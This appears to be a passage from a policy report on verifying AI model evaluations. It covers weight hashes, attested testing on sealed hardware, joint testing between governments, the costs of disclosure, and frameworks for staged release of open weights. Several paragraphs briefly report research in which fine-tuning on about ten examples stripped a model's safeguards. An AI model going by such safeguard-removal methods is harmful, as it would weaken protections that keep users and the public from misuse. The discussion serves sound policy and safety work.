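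Developers of open-weight models could publish a hash of the weights they tested. This takes almost no effort, and software distributors have done it for decades. If Meta had published the hash of the Llama 4 version it entered on LMArena, readers could have seen at once that it wasn't the version they could download. But a hash only identifies a file, so rounding GLM-5.2's weights to 8 bits produces a new hash even if the model's answers barely change.

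Users of a closed model never receive the weights, so they can't compute the hash. A secure machine could do it for them:

1. The developer loads the weights, filters and harness onto a machine whose processors keep their memory sealed, even from the machine's owner.
2. The machine computes a hash of everything loaded and signs it with a key that the chipmaker built into the hardware. This signed statement is called an attestation.
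3. The tester checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the developer published.
4. The tester sends encrypted questions, which only the sealed software can read, and receives the answers.

This would protect both sides, since the tester wouldn't receive the weights and the developer wouldn't see the questions. Epoch AI could have used such a machine to run its reserved FrontierMath problems on an OpenAI model without exposing them to OpenAI. The tester would still have to trust the chipmaker and make sure the sealed software didn't copy the questions elsewhere.

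*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recommends safeguards including sealed machines of this kind, known as trusted execution environments. Gomes also favours chips that log training runs. Such logs might one day help check claims like DeepSeek's GPU-hours, but they couldn't verify past training on ordinary chips.

Hashing is mature, but sealed machines are much less proven for the largest models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes even at 8 bits each, more than one chip can hold, so the seal would have to cover many chips and the connections between them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody has yet demonstrated related methods, in which a model runs only after an authorised decryption step, at the scale of the most advanced models.

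An attested test would make a comparison between an open-weight and a closed model more trustworthy, because each score would belong to an identified version, but it wouldn't improve the benchmark itself. In a test of safeguards, attestation could prove that the filters were on, but not that they would stop a more skilled attacker. Customers would also need attestations from the public service to know that they were getting the same filters.

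### Testing across borders

Governments could also check one another's results. Since November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States have worked together in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now concentrates on how to measure what AI systems can do. Its members can agree on methods and share results, as the American and British institutes did when they tested Kimi K3 together.

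China isn't a member, so the network can't by itself settle disputes about how Chinese and American models compare. The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, where they could discuss joint tests. In one simple arrangement, each government would write half the tasks, publish a hash of them before testing begins, and run all the tasks on models from both countries. If both governments got the same result, it would be much harder to dismiss as propaganda than CAISI's figures are.

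The two countries would have unequal things to offer in such a deal. American officials can already download and test DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models without permission, while Chinese officials would need American companies to give them access to Claude or GPT. China could offer access to its models before their release, or the refusal tests that its companies file with the government. American companies would probably worry that Chinese testers could use the access to distill their models. Sealed machines wouldn't prevent that, because the testers would still see the models' answers.

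Joint testing by two rival governments would work best for comparing models' abilities in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Safeguards are harder to test jointly, because a government that finds a reliable jailbreak may not want its rival to have it. Shared hacking tests could also reveal which weaknesses each side knows about. The governments could start by testing whether models refuse openly malicious requests that use publicly known jailbreaks. This would reveal little to the other side, but it would miss the most dangerous attacks.

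### What companies and evaluators lose by disclosing more

Competitors can learn very little about how a company trained its model from token budgets, numbers of attempts and model versions, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them. A harness can be more valuable to copy. OpenAI's memory features, for example, greatly improved Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, so the company has some reason to describe them without publishing all the code.

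Testers can use a model's raw reasoning to see whether it guessed or cheated, but competitors could train their own models on that reasoning. Companies can limit this risk by showing the reasoning only to selected testers under contract. Developers of open-weight models have less to protect, because anyone running the weights can collect as much of the reasoning as they like.

Publishing test questions also makes them less useful to evaluators, because developers can then train on them. NIST has started a voluntary programme, AI Technology Evaluation, that tests models on unpublished data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* says the programme aims for more objective results than public benchmarks provide. Defense One (2026) reports that it will begin with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't yet help anyone compare coding models or judge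 safeguards.

Mistakes in test questions can go unnoticed when the questions are secret, as they did in FrontierMath. An evaluator could publish a hash of the questions before testing and release the questions once it stops using them. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had changed the questions and look for errors, but only after people had relied on the scores.

Better tests also cost more. An attempt that uses ten million tokens can cost about ten times as much as one that uses a million, and a full curve takes many attempts. This would strain the budgets of universities and small nonprofits more than those of the companies they test, unless governments or developers paid for the computing.

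### Releasing weights and restricting them

The most serious drawback of disclosure comes from releasing the weights, because nobody can take them back. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a risk framework by Tse and colleagues that sorts models into three zones. Developers can release the weights of models in the green zone, should restrict or stage release in the yellow zone, and should suspend it in the red zone.

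Tse and colleagues want developers to judge a model by what a skilled team could get it to do after more training, rather than by how it behaves at release. They cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Ordinary users don't need that skill, because someone else can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for download. The framework therefore sets a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones.

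It also recommends comparing a new model with what people can already get, since a model that adds nothing new adds little risk. Moonshot reasoned similarly about Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over many releases, and want developers to review the overall trend as well.

Outsiders would find the framework hard to enforce. It uses "holistic judgment" to weigh a model's abilities, its likely users, where they might use it and society's defences, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Still, it gives outsiders a standard for judging Z.ai's conduct, which they lacked when Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

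Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting weights can make people less safe. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. Many countries therefore depend on models they can download and adapt. If governments cut off that supply without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers outside Western rules, where nobody can see what they do.

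His evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions do more harm than good. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, yet many more chips might have reached the same buyers without export controls. In a survey by the research company Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Those employees were mostly looking for convenience, so the survey is little help in predicting what would happen if attackers couldn't download a powerful model.

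Gomes also points out that closed models can be tampered with. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples through the company's own customisation service, at a cost of less than $0.20. However, OpenAI keeps control of that service. Tse and colleagues generally favour openness, but they list the loss of such control among the main risks of releasing weights.

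Gomes would prefer to keep weights widely available and build safeguards into the chips that run them, overseen by an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. He acknowledges that older chips lack the necessary features and that monitoring chips raises questions about civil liberties. Since the hardware isn't ready, his argument supports developing it more than it supports releasing every model now.

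Restrictions would also make claims harder to check. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, CAISI and everyone else could no longer test their models without permission. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned the US government against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to Stanford HAI. But delaying the release of the most capable models by a few weeks would preserve most of the benefit of open release.

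Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and released the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, though Z.ai helped write the framework and so was describing its own release. A staged release lets outsiders find a danger while the developer can still withhold the weights, provided the developer doesn't choose only friendly testers and the testers can publish what they find.
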